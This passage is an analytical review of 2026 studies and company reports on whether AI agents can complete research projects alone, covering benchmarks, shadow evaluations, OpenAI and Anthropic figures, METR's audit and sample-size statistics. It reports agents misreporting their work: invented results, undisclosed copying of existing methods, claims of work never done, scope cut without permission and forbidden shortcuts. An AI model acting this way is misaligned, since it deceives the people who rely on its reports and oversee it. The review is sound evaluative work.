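None of the 117 papers met the standard of a top conference. Codex misreported the least, often because it wrote up small pilot studies that supported no strong claim. With more powerful chips, its average score from the reviewers with file access fell from 4.51 to 4.26. The agents seem to have lacked good experimental plans rather than computing power.

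Other AI reviewers have similar faults. *The AI Scientist* includes one, and Yamada and colleagues report that on papers from 2025 it had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted and on rejected papers) of 66 per cent, the same as human reviewers in an earlier experiment. But it accepted 52 per cent of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17 per cent for the human reviewers. This leniency would benefit a system that produces many weak papers.

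A survey, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), cites audits in which AI reviewers inflated the scores of AI-written papers and rewarded confident overclaiming. Using several AI reviewers doesn't clearly solve the problem. Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026), in *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, had three models score 75 AI-written papers and concluded that such a panel is consistent enough to compare systems. But GPT-5.4's scores correlated only weakly with the other reviewers' scores (about 0.32), and reviewers that do agree may miss the same flaws.

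### Shadow evaluations

In a shadow evaluation, an agent receives the central question of a strong unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the agent's answer. Because the paper is unpublished, the agent can't find the authors' answer online or remember it from training. The graders know the question well because they have spent months on it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

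One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect a change in the character of the data given to a model that analyses tables. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. It had six days, $3,000 of API credit for its own use of the model, separate credit for renting chips, and full internet access. Its goal was to produce a paper good enough for NeurIPS.

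The authors gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the other paper 1 ("strong reject"). They were impressed by the literature reviews, and said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The agents also did all the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although 9 of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The trouble began when the first hypotheses failed. Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring weaknesses:

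- Poor judgement about what makes research publishable. The agents relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and treated a few failed attempts as proof that an approach could not work.
- Uncreative responses to problems. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. They mostly responded by adding caveats and making narrower claims.
- Too little backtracking. One agent had rejected six approaches after 14 hours. With 110 hours left before the original deadline, it settled on arguing that no such detector could exist.
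- Poor awareness of resources. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and chose a method after 5. Both agents finished with more than half their API credit unspent.
- Instruction drift, meaning that they increasingly ignored instructions as the work went on. Both papers exceeded the page limit, which is enough for NeurIPS to reject a paper unread.

The AI reviews included many of the human experts' objections. But they listed the fatal flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. The agents also relied on the most lenient review, from the Stanford reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

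Unlike many of ResearchArena's papers, these two were honest. The lead agents caught five cases in which subordinate agents had invented or misrepresented results. When they first submitted their papers, they also reported that their own reviewer still rated the work a "weak reject", so a user would have known not to rely on it.

People helped the agents by fixing a bug in the scaffold, extending the deadline by a day and asking for a clearer rewrite. This help would have disqualified a success under the strict criterion, but it makes the failures more informative, because the agents fell short even with it.

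To test whether the scaffold was to blame, the team gave the data-change question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own coding scaffold. This agent had the opposite budgeting problem, spending its $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It did better by finding a dataset with a real change in it, but it again ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new.

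Two questions are too few for a general conclusion about AI research. The graders also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. They coauthored the evaluation, and some of its core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team disclosed this and released reviews and logs so that others can judge. Bias is a poor explanation for the rejections, though, because the papers exceeded the page limit and the agents' own reviewer wouldn't accept them.

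### Rediscovering a known advance

InnovationEval, the Epoch AI test in which agents passed off random variation as progress, measures success with a number instead of an expert's opinion. Owen and Bye used a recent human invention as the standard, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They measured how much of SDPO's improvement over an older method an agent could match with a technique of its own.

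Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had never seen the SDPO paper, and the test blocked internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour's use of one AI training chip. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement. Sol's achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but it made training much slower. When compared after similar running times, Sol's technique achieved only 15 per cent of SDPO's gain, and even that improvement seems to have come from existing methods that Sol copied.

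The write-ups hid most of this. They described the new mechanisms at length, though these had little effect, and barely mentioned earlier work, though the models' reasoning showed that they had used it. Owen and Bye had to check each result themselves, which removes much of the benefit of delegating the research.

Newer models came out before the study was finished, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. This made them unsuitable for testing invention, but they could still be used to test whether knowing the method was enough to match the original result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so in its write-up. It had also searched the starting code for the technique's name. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. In a separate run, Fable 5 received the text of the paper. None of the three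 matched the original result.

Supplying the idea was not enough, so Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck as well as coming up with them. This qualifies the finding from the shadow evaluations that agents can do the engineering. An agent may be able to keep hundreds of experiments running but still be unable to get a delicate training technique to work as well as its inventors did.

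The 15 per cent figure compares the agents with SDPO, a single technique chosen after it had succeeded. Many human attempts to improve training fail, so the figure doesn't show that the agents were 15 per cent as good as human researchers. A fairer comparison would give several human teams the same brief and the same 3,000 GPU-hours. Their typical result might also be well below SDPO's, though they would presumably be less likely to present noise as a discovery.

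### Open problems from other sciences

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on whole research projects about problems that nobody had solved. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to existing papers in fields such as plasma physics, quantum computing and materials science. One project was to find out how much hardware noise a quantum-computing method can tolerate before its output fails. The scientists also specified what a successful paper would have to establish.

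Nine agents attempted all 15 projects. They had the original paper, its code and data, internet access and no time limit. If an agent stopped early, the testers could relaunch it up to five times. The average attempt took about 14 hours, and a paper had to meet three conditions:

- integrity, meaning that its claims match the code and logs;
- completeness, meaning that it includes everything the brief requires;
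- sufficiency, meaning that the research clears the scientist's bar.

None of the 135 papers met all three criteria, and 114 failed the integrity check. GPT-6 Astra passed it on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. None of the other six agents' papers passed.

A paper fails the integrity check if it breaks any one rule, so the result doesn't mean that 114 papers were fraudulent. The result would be easier to interpret if human papers had gone through the same check. Still, the most common faults were serious, including claims of work the agent had never done and numbers that contradicted its own records. The agents also knew all the conditions in advance.

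The AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, graded the work using detailed checklists that the scientists had reviewed and edited. This is more reliable than asking for an overall opinion, because each item is something specific the judge can look for in the files. But GPT-6 Astra was also one of the models tested, so its lead over the others could partly reflect a bias toward its own way of working.

Lee and colleagues found that the agents checked their own work too leniently, backtracked too little and reduced the scope of projects without permission. Much of this matches the results of the shadow evaluations, although the fields, graders and most of the models were different. The weaknesses found in the shadow evaluations are therefore less likely to be specific to the two machine-learning questions they used.

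### Where AI beats the experts

AI systems do much better when they are given the problem and the measure of success. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models choose experiments and learn from the results, using eight open-ended AI research tasks such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested describes each experiment in words. A separate coding agent, always based on Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports back.

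The study also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and under the same limits of 40 GPU-hours and 120 hours of elapsed time. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison. The main measure is the compute multiplier:

> compute multiplier = GPU-hours the expert needs to reach a score / GPU-hours the model needs to reach it

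Because two attempts rarely end with the same score, the comparison uses the weaker attempt's final score. If the expert finishes 40 hours of work with a score that the model reached after 20, the multiplier is 2. Each model's result is a geometric mean over repeated attempts and tasks.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning that it used experimental compute more than twice as efficiently as the best expert attempts. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

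The quality of the models' final results has risen more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Models have thus recently improved mostly in how quickly they reach a good result, and less in how good their best result is. The confidence interval is wide partly because of large differences between the eight tasks, so the exact figure of 2.3 matters less than the finding that a model now matches or exceeds the best expert attempts.

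### How both findings can hold

The difference in results can't be due only to Opus 5.5 being better than the models that failed at whole projects, because Opus 5.5 also attempted the 15 projects in *Into the Unknown* and completed none. And Opus 4.8, which produced the two rejected papers in the shadow evaluations, still had a multiplier of 0.84 on TasteVal, not far below the best experts.

The separate coding agent does not explain it either. When Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both the research and the coding, its multiplier was 0.80, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0.84.

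A more important difference is that TasteVal provides a clear score, usually within ten minutes. To measure how much this helps, the study hid the scoring method on four tasks and described the goal only in general terms. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, the drops aren't statistically significant, and the comparison is unfair to the models because the experts had kept their access to scores. But the results suggest that a model that matches experts on a well-defined problem may lose much of its efficiency when it has to decide what counts as progress.

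TasteVal also protects agents from some of their mistakes. A hidden test set determines the final result, so mistaking a lucky score for a discovery doesn't improve a model's result. The strongest human experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. Skipping this check wastes some computing time on TasteVal, but in a paper it can lead to a false finding. The three-month machine-learning project was harder in this respect because the test itself was contaminated.

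TasteVal and InnovationEval also differ in how much invention they require. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system classify 540 of the models' final TasteVal submissions, and it found none with a component new to the literature. Most of the stronger ones combined known techniques. The human experts' submissions contained no such inventions either, so a model could match the best experts on TasteVal without inventing anything. InnovationEval required a new technique.

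Finally, TasteVal leaves out the choice of problem. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) came closer to testing this by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60 per cent of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for another human researcher and 50 per cent for guessing. Researchers can be wrong about which proposals will succeed, so agreement with them is an imperfect measure. In METR's tests of judgement-heavy work, models also fell short of expert standards.

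A laboratory can therefore benefit greatly from a model that can't complete a cycle. Suppose it spends half of its experiment time on problems with a clear score, and AI makes that half 2.3 times as efficient. The total time needed would fall by 28 per cent, even though people would still choose the problems and handle the other half. This is consistent with Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, which describes the model as "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers".

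### Three ways to grade a research project

The conflicting results also come from different ways of grading.

| Method | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic scoring, as in TasteVal | Cheap, repeatable and the same for people and AI | Requires a project whose success fits into a number |
| Blind peer review, as with The AI Scientist | Holds AI and human papers to the same standard | Noisy, and reviewers rarely check the underlying work in detail |
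| Grading by the original authors, as in the shadow evaluations | Graders know the question well enough to recognise real progress | Slow, and the graders know that AI wrote the paper |

Automatic scores still need an audit, even though automatic scoring seems the most objective. In InnovationEval, the agents' reruns would have made their techniques look better than they were if nobody had read the transcripts. TasteVal used an AI auditor to look for forbidden shortcuts and confirmed each case by hand. The most common shortcut was training on data reserved for checking the results.

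Blind review avoids prejudice against AI, but its decisions are partly luck. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in 2014 and 2021 in which NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review. Developers can exploit this by submitting many papers, because AI-written papers are cheap. At ResearchArena's price of $9 each, 100 papers would cost $900. If each had a 5 per cent chance of acceptance, about five would get in, and a developer who mentioned only those five would seem to have a capable system. An acceptance is therefore weak evidence of capability unless the developer discloses every submission.

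Original authors are much harder to fool. They are also probably biased toward harshness, so an acceptance from them would be stronger evidence than a rejection. To reduce this bias, evaluators could commission human researchers to answer the same question with the same budget, then give the original authors all the papers without saying who wrote which. This would also provide the human comparison that most of these tests lack. It would be expensive, since each expert attempt at even a 40-GPU-hour task in TasteVal cost about $9,000, and a six-day project would cost more.

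The best way to test a claim about a full cycle is to use different methods for different parts of the claim. Software can measure a technique's gain on fresh data, and auditors can compare the paper with the logs. That leaves experts to judge whether the question was worth asking and whether the work answered it.

### Which models the tests cover

AI models improve faster than researchers can run and publish these tests, so most of the results describe older systems.

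| Study | Models tested | Newer models missing |
|---|---|---|
| Yamada and colleagues, workshop papers | Models available by early 2025 | All the models below |
| Zhang and colleagues | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5 | Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and everything later |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 5 and 5.5, Fable 5 and 5.1, GPT-6 Astra |
| Owen and Bye | Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol; Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra with probable knowledge of the answer | Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra |
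| Lee and colleagues | Nine models, including Fable 5, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 and 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Twenty models, including Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra |

None of the studies covers Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which both came out in November. ScientistTwo's results, from September, also predate them.

Restrictions on models also make the results harder to interpret. Kirgis and colleagues left out Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research. The same limits may have lowered Fable 5's results on InnovationEval, unless Epoch AI had access to an unrestricted version. On TasteVal, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight tasks, though excluding that task for every model hardly changed their results.

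Newer models could do much better, as Fable 5.2 did on the Remote Labor Index. But poor backtracking and lenient self-checking appeared in both the shadow evaluations and the later tests with newer models, so these weaknesses may not disappear as quickly as coding errors did. The follow-up shadow evaluations should help settle this, but Kirgis and colleagues planned to use GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5, which already have successors.

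## Evidence from inside AI companies

AI companies can watch their newest models work on real research, which outside tests can't do. But much of what they publish is about how much faster people work with AI rather than what AI completes alone, and the two can differ widely. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* summarises surveys in which Anthropic's researchers estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Yet only one of 18 thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four more gave it a 50 per cent chance of being able to do so after three months of work on its scaffold.

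### How a doubled pace can leave half the work to people

Suppose AI makes a share *s* of the work go *k* times faster, and the rest takes as long as before. A job that took one unit of time now takes 1 − *s* for the unchanged part and *s*/*k* for the faster part, so:

> total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

If *s* is one half, the total speed-up can't exceed 2, even if AI does its half instantly. A company that has doubled its pace could still have people doing half of the original work without AI.

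| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 3 times faster | 10 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 75% | 2 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 |

The table gives a total of 2 for two very different situations. In one, AI does half the work instantly, so it must be doing that half alone. In the other, AI makes three-quarters of the work three times faster, but it might finish nothing alone, because a researcher could be steering it the whole time. The total doesn't distinguish between these situations, and both companies might produce nothing if their people left.

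Suppose that coding and running experiments take up 60 per cent of the three-month machine-learning project, and AI makes them ten times faster. The project then takes about six weeks, a speed-up of 2.2. Someone still has to do the rest, such as choosing the filters and suspecting that test questions have leaked, and that work now takes up 87 per cent of the time. OpenAI similarly says that the tasks in its own research that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks.

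### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built its "research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks under human direction. Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't rule out human help during a task.

By mid-August, the research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, the figure that attracted most attention. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people had worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this ratio means 24.8 hours of agent running time per eight-hour human day, added up over all the agents running at once, including those started by other agents. The figure measures use, so an agent that spends six hours on a hopeless approach adds six times as much to the total as one that does a day's work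 in an hour.

Spending is another measure of use. At the prices OpenAI charges its customers, the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day for agents in mid-August, and the top tenth of users more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers were using up to $23,000 a day by November. For comparison, a researcher paid $25,000 a month costs about $1,200 per working day.

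OpenAI has better evidence that agents have replaced some human work. Several of its teams held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Posts in one of the main internal channels for technical help also declined, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions didn't move to another channel run by people. This suggests that agents now handle many troubleshooting requests from start to finish, though each request is a small part of a research cycle.

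High-level planning made up a very small share of the text that the agents produced. People still set priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

In the September report, OpenAI also used an AI agent to classify the outcomes of tasks that researchers had delegated to agents, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But over the six months before the report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, so most weren't completed autonomously. These tasks were also much shorter than the "few days" in the definition of an intern.

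The chart of success over time omits points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users, which is reasonable. But these success rates also leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could skew them considerably. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks, the classifier can determine the outcome of 60, and 30 of those succeeded. The reported success rate would be 50 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent. The uncertain tasks probably include much of the work that is hard to check, where agents have done worst in outside tests.

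### The November figures

OpenAI published a second report on 18 November, with estimates of how often agents finish tasks without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results. Task lengths are again estimates of how long a person would need.

| Length of task | Unassisted success in March | Unassisted success in October |
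|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates are much more relevant to autonomous completion than running time is. They improved substantially in seven months, especially on the longer tasks, where the rate nearly tripled. But agents still needed help or failed on about two-thirds of the tasks that would take a person most of a working day.

Applying METR's logistic curve for time horizons, and assigning every task in a group the group's middle length, gives a rough estimate of the 50 per cent horizon for unassisted work at OpenAI. It rose from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October. Recent models have a horizon of about 40 hours on METR's benchmark tasks. Part of the difference comes from the stricter standard for unassisted work, under which an intervention counts against the agent even if the researcher only changed their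 mind about what they wanted. The rest is probably because real research involves incomplete instructions and unfamiliar code.

Success also depended heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent at writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. A training run produces steady measurements that an agent can watch, and the right response is often to report a problem or restart the run. Serving code has to be correct and fast on a particular company's computers, and writing it is presumably harder to learn from public examples.

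If a project needed one task of each type, and the two outcomes were independent, agents would complete both without help only 20 per cent of the time. Udinmwen quotes OpenAI's conclusion that "humans are still central to AI development".

### Anthropic's account

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company's progress towards recursive self-improvement, which it defines as an AI system fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor. By the company's account, people wrote all the code themselves until 2023, then copied short pieces from chatbots, then used agents that could edit whole files. Today's agents can run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. The next stage, in which models build and train their successors, is dated "20XX?". "We are not there yet," Anthropic writes, though it thinks this could happen sooner than most institutions are prepared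 for.

The account's best-known figure is that Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. This shows that agents have changed how the company works, but code is only one input to research, so the figure doesn't directly measure how much research has sped up.

Kwa (2026), who works at METR, estimated the speed-up that the extra code implies. Assuming each line is as good and as concise as before, Kwa concluded that all the standard economic models suggest coding agents alone more than double researchers' output, though others at METR disagree.

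In the Cobb-Douglas model, a common model of this kind, if the amount of code rises eightfold and the amount of other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 8ᵃ, where *a* is the share of time that researchers spend on coding. That factor is about 2.8 if coding takes half their time, and 2 if it takes a third.

In the model, extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, for example when researchers test ten ideas because they can't tell which is best. If each result needs fixed amounts of coding and other work, however, the other work strictly limits how many results researchers can produce. A commenter on Kwa's note pointed out that code output can then at most double if coding used to take half the time and nobody writes wasted code. An eightfold increase would then mean that coding used to take far more than half the time, or that researchers now use more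 code for each result. The second explanation is plausible, because people who can get code with little effort will ask for tools and checks that they would once have done without.

Workers can estimate their own speed-up in surveys, but people are poor judges of it. Respondents to a METR (2026) survey reported a median speed-up of three times from AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. These figures can differ because someone who writes three times as many scripts does not necessarily produce three times as much value. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI had helped them.

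Anthropic's staff surveys have further problems. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and concluded that the survey cited in the report was little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. The later survey, of 18 researchers, is no larger. One of the 18 thought that Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level colleague. If they were a random sample, that result would be consistent with anything from almost none to 27 per cent of researchers thinking so.

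### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The most thorough outside study of an AI company's research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's methods. The investigation lasted eleven weeks, from August to October, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

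METR estimates that the pace of Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The public evidence for this is mostly Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the company's score on this index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

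Access to unreleased models affected the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier estimate, made without the newest internal models, was about 1.7. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR suggests that the index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would exaggerate the recent growth, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

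A faster rise in scores doesn't show that AI caused it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, but thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. Under the bottleneck formula, that would require AI to speed up at least 44 per cent of the work, so people could still be doing up to 56 per cent without it. This estimate is rough because progress also depends on the computing power researchers have for experiments.

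METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life" that suggested such contributions might come soon. This finding has attracted far less attention than the roughly twofold acceleration found in the same investigation, but it is more important for judging whether a system can complete a full cycle of work on its own.

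Some outsiders had expected a smaller acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Such figures can look inconsistent when they measure different things. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, estimated that AI had made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times faster. If engineering were half of the work, the formula would give a total speed-up of 1.2 times.

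One reason for caution about METR's result is that readers have to rely on METR's judgement for the parts of the case that persuaded it most. Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't public, and METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers.

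Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation, which makes growth harder to measure.

### Which measurements bear on autonomy

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed metrics for tracking how far companies have automated AI research, and how this affects the pace of progress and people's ability to oversee it. The table sorts eleven of these metrics by what they can show about AI systems completing work on their own.

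| Metric | Bearing on autonomous completion |
|---|---|
| Evaluations of AI on research tasks | Direct, if the test covers a whole project |
| Randomised trials comparing people and AI | Direct, if one group consists of AI working alone |
| Researchers' use of their time | Indirect: shows which stages still need people |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Indirect: shows whether people hand over the choice of what to do |
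| Later reviews of how well oversight worked | Indirect: shows how often people missed AI's errors |
| Lists of what AI systems may do without approval | Shows permission, which may differ from ability |
| Incidents in which AI subverts its instructions or controls | Little, though it affects whether unsupervised work is safe |
| Staff surveys of productivity | None: measures perceived speed-up |
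| Number of researchers | None alone: a company may hire more people because AI makes each more productive |
| How the company divides its computing power | None alone: measures use |
| Share of spending that goes on computing and other capital | None alone: measures use |

Chan and colleagues note that companies can collect the last three fairly easily, while randomised trials take much more effort. Evaluations are unusual in being both straightforward and potentially direct, but most existing ones test software engineering and leave out the choice of research ideas. The easiest data to publish are therefore mostly about AI use. OpenAI's November report covers several of these metrics, including agent use compared with the cost of human labour, how researchers spend their time, and their views on working with AI.

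Chan and colleagues recommend combining metrics, since each has weaknesses that others can offset. For autonomy, it would be useful to combine data on how researchers spend their time with later reviews of oversight. If researchers spent almost no time on analysis and reviews found few errors, agents would probably be doing that stage well. But if errors rose as researchers spent less time, people would merely have stopped checking. Companies could restrict access to commercially sensitive metrics to auditors or governments.

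None of the eleven directly measures what share of a company's real projects finish without human intervention. OpenAI's unassisted success rates come closest, but they cover tasks of a few hours that researchers have already defined.

### Interests, access and a changing mix of tasks

AI companies have data that no outsider can match, but they also have a stake in what the data show. A company raising money may want its AI to look powerful, while one whose safety policy sets a limit on acceleration may prefer results below that limit.

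*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, but of less than a factor of 2. In a private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2. It thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up factor of 1.97.

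A factor of 2 matters because it is the trigger in Anthropic's policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra reports that by early November, Anthropic had acknowledged in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

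METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 plausible, a range wide enough that a company can choose a figure on either side of 2 without inventing anything. None of this shows that Anthropic's August statement was dishonest, since its staff really were unsure.

Outside investigators reduce this problem but don't remove it. METR took no payment from Anthropic but had free access to its models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticises redactions. It is willing to criticise them anyway, which makes the rest of its account easier to trust.

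Even accurate data can mislead, because researchers keep changing which tasks they give to AI. OpenAI found that between January and August its researchers delegated more work of every kind, with notable growth in technical help and monitoring runs. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79 per cent on monitoring tasks and 25 per cent on serving-code tasks. If monitoring grows from a fifth of these tasks to half, the overall success rate rises from 36 to 52 per cent, even though the agents haven't improved at either kind.

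Changes in the mix of tasks can also hide progress. As agents get better, people trust them with harder work, which lowers the average success rate. Grouping tasks by length removes some of this effect, but two four-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. A company could correct for the mix by publishing success rates for each type of work over time and averaging them with fixed weights, much as statisticians do with prices in a price index.

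The choice of tasks has caused similar problems in experiments. METR used to measure speed-up by asking developers to list tasks, then randomly choosing which ones they could use AI for. In METR (2026), a developer admitted leaving out tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, to avoid having to do them without AI. Omitting the tasks on which AI helps most makes the measured speed-up too small.

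METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study that gave all participants the same task. They had eight hours of active work to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, and METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

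That figure compares two AI models, so it doesn't measure the gain over working without AI, and it comes from one task with a clear score. It also doesn't show how much the people contributed. Adding a group in which Fable 5 worked alone would measure that too, on the same task. If that group matched the people using Fable 5, the people would have added nothing to the result, but if it stalled after an hour, the 1.8 would depend on human help.

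## What would show that the threshold has been crossed

An announcement that AI can now do research by itself could mean that a system has completed one full cycle alone, that it completes most of the cycles it attempts, or that it does so in every kind of project that is normal in the field. A developer can truthfully announce one completed cycle and leave the public to assume that the system could do the whole field's work.

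| Claim | Evidence it needs | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The system has completed a cycle once | One sound result and a complete record of the work | How often it fails |
| It completes cycles reliably | A high success rate on projects that the developer did not choose | Whether its failures all fall in one kind of project |
| It does so across the domain's normal range | A high success rate in each main kind of project | Whether it could handle new kinds |

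One well-documented success shows that a system can complete a full cycle, even if it failed 99 times before, so the quality of the documentation matters more than the success rate. Such a success may be enough evidence for a government worried about codebreaking. But one success in one attempt is consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true success rate as low as 5 per cent, so it is a poor reason for a laboratory to hand over its projects to the system.

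### How many projects a test needs

A mediocre system could succeed at all *n* projects in a random sample from the domain by luck. To allow for this, statisticians find the success rate at which a perfect score would happen only 5 per cent of the time, and treat lower rates as implausible. That rate is the *n*th root of 0.05, so twenty successes in twenty projects support a true success rate above 86 per cent.

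The same reasoning limits what failures can show. If a system fails all *n* projects, its true success rate could still be as high as 1 minus the *n*th root of 0.05. For the shadow evaluations, in which both papers were rejected, that upper limit is 78 per cent, so the reviewers' detailed objections are better evidence than the count. Each agent that Lee and colleagues tested failed all 15 projects, which gives an upper limit of 18 per cent.

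A test that allows no failures will reject many good systems. The table shows how many projects are needed to support a given success rate at 95 per cent confidence.

| True success rate is above | With no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |

A system that succeeds on 90 per cent of projects has only a 23 per cent chance of completing 14 out of 14, and a 41 per cent chance of failing no more than twice in 30. A test would need roughly 80 projects to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that this system's success rate is above 80 per cent. At $90,000 each, those projects would cost $7.2 million.

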